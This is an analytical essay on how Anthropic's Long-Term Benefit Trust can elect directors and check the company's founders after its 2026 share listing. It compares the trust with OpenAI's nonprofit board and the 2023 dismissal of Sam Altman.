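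The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement instead gives the right to sue to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. People with money at risk could therefore sue trustees who obstruct a profitable plan, but Morley and colleagues mention nobody who could sue trustees for neglecting the public.

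The trust's main power comes from its Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove the Class T directors. These shares carried a very small financial claim in 2023, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gives them no financial claim and no vote on general stockholder matters. Anthropic says in its July 2026 announcement, *Ben Bernanke appointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits, and are paid only for their time and service.

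This power is indirect. The trustees cannot give directors orders, and Class T directors owe the same fiduciary duties as the other directors, so trustees who wanted to stop a model's release would have to persuade the board or replace directors in time.

Anthropic phased in the trust's right to elect directors. The trust would start with one of five seats, then get a second and a third as time passed or the company raised money, giving it a majority within four years. Anthropic said it wanted room to correct an experimental design, and that a young company works best with few people to consult, while checks matter more as its effects on society grow. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' article gave the dates or sums that would trigger each step, so readers of either could not tell whether a seat was empty because the trustees were slow or because they did not yet have the right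 to fill it.

Anthropic's board now has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, reports that the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. One of those four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three alone, one short of a majority.

### How trustees get their places

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected new members by majority vote to one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Morley and colleagues compare this to how nonprofit hospitals choose their directors, and say that short terms ensure that trustees regularly reassess one another. One-year terms weakened the release committee at Alder, the invented developer, because the chief executive decided on renewals. Anthropic's trustees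 decide on one another's renewals, which protects them much better against management, though a majority could still drop a colleague who kept dissenting.

Under the 2023 terms, the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. The prospectus also requires them to notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee in advance, according to Zinner. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, co-founder and board chair, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in this role, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters story from October 2026, explains that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls a majority of the board seats. The trust's control of the board has therefore allowed an executive to join the committee that is told about new trustees. As far as the published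 rules show, the committee cannot veto a candidate. The trustees may also ignore its views, though outsiders cannot know whether they ever have.

For most of the trust's life, outsiders could not check its internal rules. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that acting against people with huge financial incentives is so hard that a trust agreement could easily leave the trustees helpless in practice, even if its drafters meant well. Supporters could answer that people with reputations to lose would be unlikely to join a sham. Their decision to join is some evidence, since new trustees could presumably read the agreement first, but it is no substitute for letting outsiders read it too.

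Anthropic was slow to disclose the trust's terms. On October 7, loops (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the same site, noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, to which the trust appeared to be a party, was public. The voting agreement could in principle restrict whom the trust appoints. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The prospectus for the share sale then set out some of the rules, revealing more than Anthropic had in response to three years of requests.

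### The appointments, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Directors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | None yet elected by the trust | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson |
| December 2023 | | Matheny leaves |
| April 2024 | | Christiano leaves |
| May 2024 | The trust appoints Jay Kreps | |
| May 2025 | The trust appoints Reed Hastings | |
| June 2025 | | Richard Fontaine joins |
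| January 2026 | | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins |
| February 13, 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | |
| April 14, 2026 | The trust appoints Vas Narasimhan; Anthropic announces a trust-appointed majority | |
| May 22, 2026 | Kreps leaves | |
| July 9, 2026 | | Ben Bernanke joins; Bahl and Robinson have left by this date |
| August 2026 | | Cuéllar leaves to work for Anthropic |
| October 21, 2026 | | Christopher Stubbs joins |
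| Early December 2026 | Kreps's seat apparently still empty | One seat empty at the last report |

The trust made little early use of its rights. Under the original plan, the trust's predecessor would have elected a first director in 2023, but the first appointee, Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent, did not join the board until May 2024. He was the only trust-appointed director for a year, until the trust chose Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The trust was also short of trustees. Christiano's departure left three, and more than a year passed before they added a fourth.

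Appointments sped up in 2026, when Liddell, a former White House official, and Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board within about two months of each other. Anthropic then said that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board. It had promised this within four years, which Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, takes to mean by September 2027. On that reading, the majority came about 17 months early.

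It is less clear which four directors made up the majority. Anthropic said that the trust had appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but its notice about Liddell did not say who had chosen him. loops infers that the trust did, assuming that the two Amodeis held the seats elected by common stockholders and Yasmin Razavi held the one elected by investors with preferred stock. Kingston at first agreed, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as the fourth. The difference matters because a majority that included her would depend on the company's own president rather than consist of four outsiders. Liddell seems the more natural reading, but Anthropic could have settled the question in its February notice.

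The trust's appointees held a majority for 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22, leaving six directors, three of them appointed by the trust. loops, who guesses that Kreps had a conflict of interest, found the seat still vacant on October 7. Anthropic does not appear to have named a successor since, so the seat had probably been empty for more than six months by early December.

An even split on the board favours management. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If all three trust-appointed (Class T) directors had opposed a plan and the other three had supported it, chief executive Dario Amodei could have passed it by breaking the tie. A fourth Class T director voting against the plan would have defeated it four to three.

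The vacancy matters because, during those months, the board prepared to take the company public and to give the founders their majority of general stockholder votes. The delay may be innocent, since searches take time and a good candidate might prefer to wait until after a share sale. The trustees also kept the right to restore the majority whenever they found someone. Even so, people who expected to need a majority would probably have treated the vacancy as urgent. In more than three years, the trust has so far fully exercised its largest power for a little over five weeks.

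### From Christiano to Bernanke

Of the five original trustees, only Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. The other four had left by the summer of 2026. Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, resigned to avoid conflicts with its policy work. Christiano took a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, so he now helps to oversee Anthropic's main rival.

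Anthropic still named Cuéllar as a trustee in July, but he was absent from the October list. He had left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. When he joined the trust, Anthropic praised his background in law, governance and international affairs, which suits his new job well.

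The move still exposes a gap in the trust's protections. Trustees may not hold equity while they serve, but no published rule stops the company from hiring them afterwards. Cuéllar went from a body that oversees the company's leadership to a post within that leadership in well under a year. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected his conduct as a trustee, and he gave up his seat, as required. But future trustees who might like to work for Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and a ban on owning shares doesn't remove that incentive. Many regulators limit such moves with a waiting period, which would be easy to add.

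Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, had a much weaker tie. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had advised the university's largest faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to several models, including Claude. He left that role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment, but stayed on the faculty's AI committee. He had therefore dealt with Anthropic on behalf of a customer. If this creates a conflict, it is mostly one for Harvard to manage, since the trust has no part in selling Claude to universities.

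Some critics say the trust's expertise has moved from AI safety towards security and public affairs. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control over AI systems less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

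The first half of the claim is correct, but the loss was smaller and earlier than the claim suggests. Christiano was the only original trustee who did technical AI safety research. Matheny knew AI policy well, though mainly from a national security perspective, and the other three ran nonprofits, two of them in global health. Christiano and Matheny had both left by April 2024, long before the recent appointments. The second half of the claim fits Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, and Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. It does not fit Bernanke, a Nobel-winning economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve, or Stubbs, whose best-known work is on the expansion of the universe. The newer trustees have more public standing than the original ones and less connection to AI research.

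Anthropic's description of the trustees is out of date. The October filing still lists AI safety first among their fields of expertise, although none of the four people then serving had made a career in it.

How much this matters depends on the task. Choosing directors mostly requires good judgment of people and a willingness to disappoint powerful people. Someone who ran a central bank through the 2008 crisis may be better at that than a machine-learning researcher, and has less need of Anthropic's approval. A trustee can also be concerned about AI without being an expert in it. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed a book arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But the trustees also receive technical assurances about dangerous models, and people who have never built or tested such a model may not notice what those assurances leave out.

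The directors could make up for this, but they have similar backgrounds. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell in October. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how to prove that a risky product is safe enough to sell and can ask for the kind of evidence a drug regulator would want. But judging whether the tests he is shown measure the danger requires a specialist, and neither the committee nor the trust includes one.

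### Notice, information and the safety policy

Besides electing directors, the trust has a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly change Anthropic or its business. loops gives two examples from the charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Anthropic calls these terms "protective provisions". Venture capital investors use the same phrase for actions that a company may not take without their consent, but here the company only has to tell the trustees beforehand. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the plan.

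The rights that Anthropic has described do not include a general veto, though press accounts have sometimes made the trust sound more powerful. Bilanz, for example, says that it can block important decisions. The trust's consent was required to convert its own shares into ordinary ones, but it would have to block a business decision through the board, where it currently seems to have half the directors.

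On paper, the trustees have good access to information. Morley and colleagues explain that an agreement with the company lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Few ethics boards have comparable rights, and "resources" might well cover hiring outside experts. Morley and colleagues do not say who decides if the trustees dispute a refusal.

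The trust also has a role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for assessing how dangerous its models are and what precautions they need. Since the first version in 2023, the board has had to consult the trust before approving changes to the policy. Anthropic now produces risk reports on its models. The trustees receive regular safety briefings, can request an outside review of a risk report, and approve the choice of reviewers.

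The trustees' power to approve the reviewers is narrow but real, because it keeps Anthropic from giving the work to a friendly firm that they distrust. A harsh review would embarrass the company and strengthen the case of any director who wanted to delay a release, but it would not by itself stop one. Beyond that, the board need only consult the trustees. It can hear their objections to a weaker policy and adopt it anyway, and their only recourse would be to change the directors. Anthropic has already loosened an earlier commitment to pause development, and the public does not know what the trustees advised.

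A decision to release a model may never reach the directors whom the trust elects. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model, and Frazier, the Texas law professor, had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide. If executives can release a model without a board vote, Class T directors who object must either have set limits in advance or act after people are already using it.

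Trustees advise the company as well as oversee it. Anthropic says they counsel the board and executives on critical decisions, and that Bernanke will contribute to its economic research. Such advice may well influence the company more than a formal power would, because executives can accept it without losing face. But it also makes the trustees partly responsible for the work they are supposed to judge. An economist who helped shape Anthropic's research on jobs would be in an awkward position if the trust later had to judge whether the company had played down the findings.

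No public record shows the trustees, or the directors they appointed, changing a decision Anthropic had made or was about to make. The trust has not publicly removed a director, criticised a release or said that it asked for an outside review. The trustees may have changed plans in private, but the trust does not publish minutes or a report on its work. Even a short annual statement of how often the trustees met, what they asked for and what the company refused would help, and it would not have to reveal commercial secrets.

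## Who can overrule the trust now that Anthropic is a listed company

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, asked in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* whether Anthropic's stockholders could end the trust. He noted that nobody outside the company could read the trust agreement. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large. The trust was fairly safe if nearly all stockholders had to agree, but if a handful of big investors were enough, they could end it whenever they wanted.

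### The failsafe

The drafters left this route open to protect stockholders against what the trustees might do, and Morley and colleagues called it a "failsafe." Trustees choose their own successors and have no money at stake, so investors would otherwise be stuck with trustees who were incompetent or pursued a private cause. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, complained to Fortune (2026) about this problem at Ben & Jerry's, where the ice-cream maker's parent company could not easily remove the independent directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained board seats.

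A follow-up post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, took a more favourable view based on the company's charter. The trust's Class T stock would last until the trust agreed to convert it, and until then Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers. The reported thresholds for a change went as high as 85% of stockholders and 75% of the board, but they date from when Anthropic was private, so they are better evidence of how difficult the founders meant a change to be than of the current rule.

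Stockholders could override the trust even though the charter protects its share from the company, because a separate document, the trust agreement, governs the people who hold the share. In the charter in force just before the listing, loops found no provision for overriding the trust. Converting the Class T share required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. From this, loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement. Stockholders who can rewrite that agreement could leave the share in place and change who the trustees are or how they must vote.

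Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy is now largely out of date. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus on October 26, 2026, including the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. The list has a stockholders' agreement but not the voting agreement, which loops worried might restrict whom the trust could appoint. Voting agreements among a private company's investors usually end when it lists, so this one may no longer matter. It would still help to know whether it limited the trustees' appointments, all of which they made between 2023 and 2026.

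### Five classes of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to Zinner, the public offering and a simultaneous private sale to seven technology companies raised nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. The listing brought a new charter with five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of their terms, and Anthropic outlines all five on the cover of its prospectus.

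| Class | Holder | Votes on | Claim on profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | When the holder joins a rival |
| F | The Founder LLC, which has the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None | After 90 days with fewer than three founders in the LLC |
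| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | The election and removal of Class T directors | None | No end date |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' and the trust's powers together as if they were percentages of one vote. The founders' 50.1% does not apply when the trust fills its board seats, and the trust has no say when stockholders vote on a proposal.

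Companies often give founders extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Class T share is much rarer. The closest familiar example is The New York Times Company, where a family trust elects most of the directors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, though, that family owns a valuable stake in the company.

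Class N shares remove one danger that worried outsiders in 2024, that Amazon and Google could help form a supermajority of stockholders to overrule the trust. Together they own about 28% of Anthropic, which would be a large part of almost any supermajority, but their Class N shares carry no vote except where the law or a specific agreement grants one. The seven companies in the private sale, including Google, also received only Class N shares.

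Those companies may have more influence through contracts. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and Zinner puts the amount due in the year after September 30 at about $70.7 billion. Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose financing as well as sales if it delayed a profitable model for long, even without anyone casting a vote. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. The company is also less exposed to such pressure than it was in the summer because it has $117 billion in new money.

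### The founders' half of the vote

Anthropic describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing stockholders to approve voting control for the founders. That control took effect when Anthropic listed.

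The Founder LLC's share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The LLC can therefore win every general vote that needs a simple majority, and Anthropic tells public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes. The founders' total voting power is higher than 50.1% because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies.

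The founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but they will not lose control by doing so. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the LLC votes. The usual argument for founder control, that founders with a large stake suffer from their own bad decisions, applies less to people who may one day have half the votes and very little of the stock. But founders who have given away most of their shares also have less to gain from a reckless release.

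A majority of the founders in the LLC decides how to vote its share. If there is no majority, the LLC's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three over a proposal that 70% of the Class A votes oppose. The LLC would then also cast 70% of its votes against the proposal, and it would fail. A deadlock therefore passes the decision to ordinary stockholders, not to the trust.

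The LLC needs at least three founders. If the number falls below three and stays there for 90 days, the Class F share lapses. With exactly three left, two of them would make a majority, and could decide every ordinary stockholder vote and choose three of Anthropic's seven directors.

The founders also gained a board seat. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, investors with preferred stock elected one, and the trust could elect four. The general vote now elects all three directors the trust can't elect, so the outside investors have lost the only seat they could fill themselves.

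### Who has to agree to a change

| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Removing a Class T director | The trust |
| Filling a Class T seat | The trust; one of the four seats also needs an additional approval |
| Replacing one of the other three directors | A majority of the general vote, which the Founder LLC has alone |
| Converting the Class T share, under the charter before the listing | The trust, and supermajorities of several share classes |
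| Changing or ending the trust against the trustees' wishes | Supermajorities of stockholders, under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023; founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing |

The last row matters most. The trust agreement filed in October contains the rules that now apply. Stokel-Walker describes changing the structure as "wickedly tricky" because several parties have to agree. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they have the Class F share, and they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

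According to the prospectus cover, the founders' 50.1% vote does not extend to the Class T directors, and employees' Class E shares carry no general vote. Founders and employees therefore cannot vote out a director chosen by the trust or reverse a particular decision by the trustees. They also could not easily amend the charter to weaken the Class T share. The directors would have to propose the amendment, and Delaware law would give the trust, as the only holder of Class T, a separate vote on any change that would harm the class's special rights.

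The claim is more plausible if "overrule" means changing the rules under which the trust operates. Class E shares have no financial value and no role in ordinary votes, so Anthropic must have created them for a special purpose, which Popular AI describes as voting on specified protections. If the trust is one of those protections, changing it requires the employees' consent, and the founders and employees could together rewrite or end the trust, as the 2023 terms let a supermajority of investors do. This is probably what Mowshowitz means. Such a power is slower and more conspicuous than a veto over the trust's decisions, but also more final.

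On this reading, the listing changed who can use the failsafe. The drafters presented it as protection for investors, but outside stockholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so even if they all agreed, they could not reach a supermajority of that vote without the founders. If the old ceiling of 85% still applied and covered general votes, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it. The failsafe would then do little for investors whom the trustees had treated badly, unless the founders shared their view.

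Employees may or may not be a good check on the founders. They know more about the company's models than any outside investor, and many joined because of its stated purpose. But they work for the founders and often own Class A stock, whose price could fall if the trust held back a product. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless it reversed the decision, according to Fortune. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar alliance of leaders and staff at Anthropic could change the trust by a vote, without having to threaten anything.

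Class E shares disappear when their holder joins a rival, which sensibly keeps competitors' employees from having a say in Anthropic's structure. But people who leave for a rival over a disagreement about safety also lose their vote, and they may be the most likely to defend the trust.

### Four against three

When every seat is filled, the board has four directors elected by the trust and three by the general vote. If the four vote together, they can stop any plan that needs the board's approval or order executives to change course. But if one of them sides with the other three, the trust's position loses four to three. The trust could then remove that director, but the board might act before a successor arrived.

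One board seat has apparently been empty since May, leaving three directors on each side. The old charter would usually have let Dario Amodei break a tie, but Anthropic has since replaced it, and the new one may not have kept this rule. If it didn't, a tied motion would fail under Delaware's default rule.

A failed motion benefits the side that doesn't need the board to act. Suppose executives want to release a dangerous model, the three Class T directors want to stop it, and the other three directors support the release.

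| | The chief executive can break a tie | Nobody can break a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Executives need the board's approval to release | The model comes out | The release is blocked |
| Executives can release unless the board forbids it | The model comes out | The model comes out |

The trust's directors win in only one of the four cases, where the tie-break no longer applies and releases need a board vote. Neither condition has been established. Frazier, the Texas law professor, knew of no explicit requirement for a board vote. According to Popular AI, Anthropic says in the prospectus that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and a release decision could easily count as either.

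If the trustees learned of the planned release a week ahead, their best move would be to fill the empty seat. But if that seat is the one that needs an additional approval, whoever gives that approval could stop them from regaining their majority. They could also replace one of their own directors, but that would not help if all three already agreed with them. Otherwise they would have to win over one of the three directors whom the founders can replace at the next election.

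If a fourth Class T director also opposed the release, the other three results would be reversed, because four of the seven votes are enough to block an approval or order a halt. The vacancy therefore weakens the trust more than anything in the new share structure does, and the trustees may be able to fill it themselves.

### The delay of November 30

Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic made the kind of decision the trust was supposed to encourage. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until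 its filters against misuse improved.

The delay was probably expensive. If the payments due in the year after September were spread evenly, about $8 billion would fall due in six weeks, whether or not a new model was in training. The delay likely cost Anthropic much less than that, because it can use the same computers to serve customers and run smaller experiments. But rivals may have gained an advantage in the meantime. The safety benefit is also uncertain. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

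The decision went further than some readers of the prospectus had expected. In October, Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. A month later, the company delayed a training run without waiting for its competitors.

Defenders of the founders' control can fairly cite this announcement. Many newly listed companies would hesitate to tell investors, less than two weeks after taking their money, that the next product would be late. Anthropic's public stockholders could sell their shares but could not vote the leadership out, which presumably made the delay easier to announce.

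The decision is much weaker evidence about the trust. Neither the trustees nor the board appears to have had a documented part in it, though they may have asked for it, approved it, or heard about it shortly beforehand. The chief executive is the only known actor, so the decision does not settle whether the trust uses its powers. A leader who chooses caution has shown good judgment, or at least good intentions, but no one has held that leader to account. Amodei could presumably also decide to start training early, and no outsider knows whether the trust's directors would have to agree.

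A delay that executives had opposed would have been a better test. Anthropic could still say, without revealing anything useful to a competitor, whether its board voted on the plan, whether the trustees saw it in advance, and who would have to approve a change to the January date.

### What governance scholars make of it

Frazier called Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". He said that founders who care about the mission may pick trustees who will protect it, but that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees also leaves the trustees' independence open to question. The listing makes that question harder to settle, because the founders now also hold a majority of the general vote.

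In the podcast episode *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed the filing with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights. Among other things, they discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk had argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that directors have strong incentives to favour stockholders and little reason to protect anyone else at stockholders' expense, whatever their companies promise. By that standard, the trust addresses the right problem, since it changes who decides whether four of the directors keep their seats. The same reasoning counts against the other three, who depend on the founders for their seats.

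The case for the new structure is that the founders' votes keep impatient investors from taking over, while the trust gives most of the board a reason to think about the public. An activist fund could buy every Class A share on the market without winning a single seat. The case against it is that the founders also run the company, so they are the people the trust most needs to be able to check. Public stockholders can no longer outvote them, they fill three board seats, and they may be able to rewrite the trust with their employees' help. This does the public little harm if the founders stay careful, but otherwise the public must rely on trustees who have yet to use their powers in a dispute.

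Once the founders leave and the Class F share lapses, ordinary stockholders will decide the general vote. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. A hostile investor would need several years to replace the directors elected by that vote, and would have no say over the trust's four seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, which is plausible because it would be the only body able to choose a majority of the board, with no founders' bloc to counter it.

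Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. According to KSL, even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. But the new holder could choose the directors who decide how much weight that benefit gets.

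## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board had more formal power in 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have today. The trustees choose directors, who still have to win a board vote to act. OpenAI's directors controlled the business through a nonprofit, could dismiss the chief executive directly, and had no stockholders who could vote them out.

Much of what the public knows about that board comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*), but by then the case had made public hundreds of private messages and testimony from several directors.

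### A business with capped returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it needed far more money than donors were giving, so it created a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, which OpenAI set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and the nonprofit would receive anything above it. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI later advised investors to think of their investment as something like a donation.

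OpenAI's directors owed their duty to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers to further the organization's purpose, and may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing that purpose (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that the cap constrained much. She told colleagues in July 2019, when Microsoft was investing $1 billion in OpenAI, that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, reports that Hood expected Microsoft to make most of its money by selling cloud computing.

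Under the 2019 agreement, the board could not merge or dissolve the company or change its structure without approval from investors who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could veto these decisions, but it had no seat on the board and no formal say over who ran the company.

### November 17 to 21

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it.

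On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman. That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They informed Altman at noon on Friday, Pacific time, and announced the dismissal immediately. Murati had told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes earlier. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chair, resigned within hours, as did several researchers.

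On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the equity they had yet to receive would cost about $25 billion. Investors were pressing for Altman's return. According to press reports at the time, the dismissal put in doubt a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, in which employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

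The directors held out through the weekend. On Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and said they stood by their decision. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed, days after voting for the dismissal.

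On Tuesday the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo kept his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Meyer (2023) pointed out the next day, in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, that Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back and that Altman had to face an internal investigation.

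### Why the directors acted

The directors said they dismissed Altman because they could no longer rely on what he told them. McCauley testified about lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, and said senior executives had raised concerns. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Toner described a pattern of deceit and manipulation of board processes, and said information from Murati and Sutskever had added to the board's existing worries.

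Toner and McCauley's best-supported example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which they learned about through social media. Altman conceded that he probably had not emailed the directors about it, but argued that this mattered less because the board had discussed a chat product for months and the launch was only a research preview.

Other parts of the case against Altman were weaker. Sutskever had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In an October 2025 deposition, posted on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her allegations with the other executives involved. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the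 review had taken place.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Toner had her own reason for friction with Altman, having co-written the CSET brief on costly signals, which appeared in October 2023 and compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to inappropriate for a director, and at one point told Altman that he supported removing her. Altman's defenders can argue that Toner voted to protect her own seat, though that would not explain why Sutskever voted the same way.

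Altman gave the jury a different account. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings". Quartz (2026) reports that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors offered little justification for it. Murati's testimony helps both sides. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), but she also said her concerns were entirely about management.

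The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

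There is good reason to be cautious about the report, because OpenAI never published it in full and the committee that commissioned it consisted of Taylor and Summers, whom Altman had proposed as directors during the negotiations. However, a committee that only wanted to clear Altman would be unlikely to have published a finding that the old board's public statement was accurate. Taylor also told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

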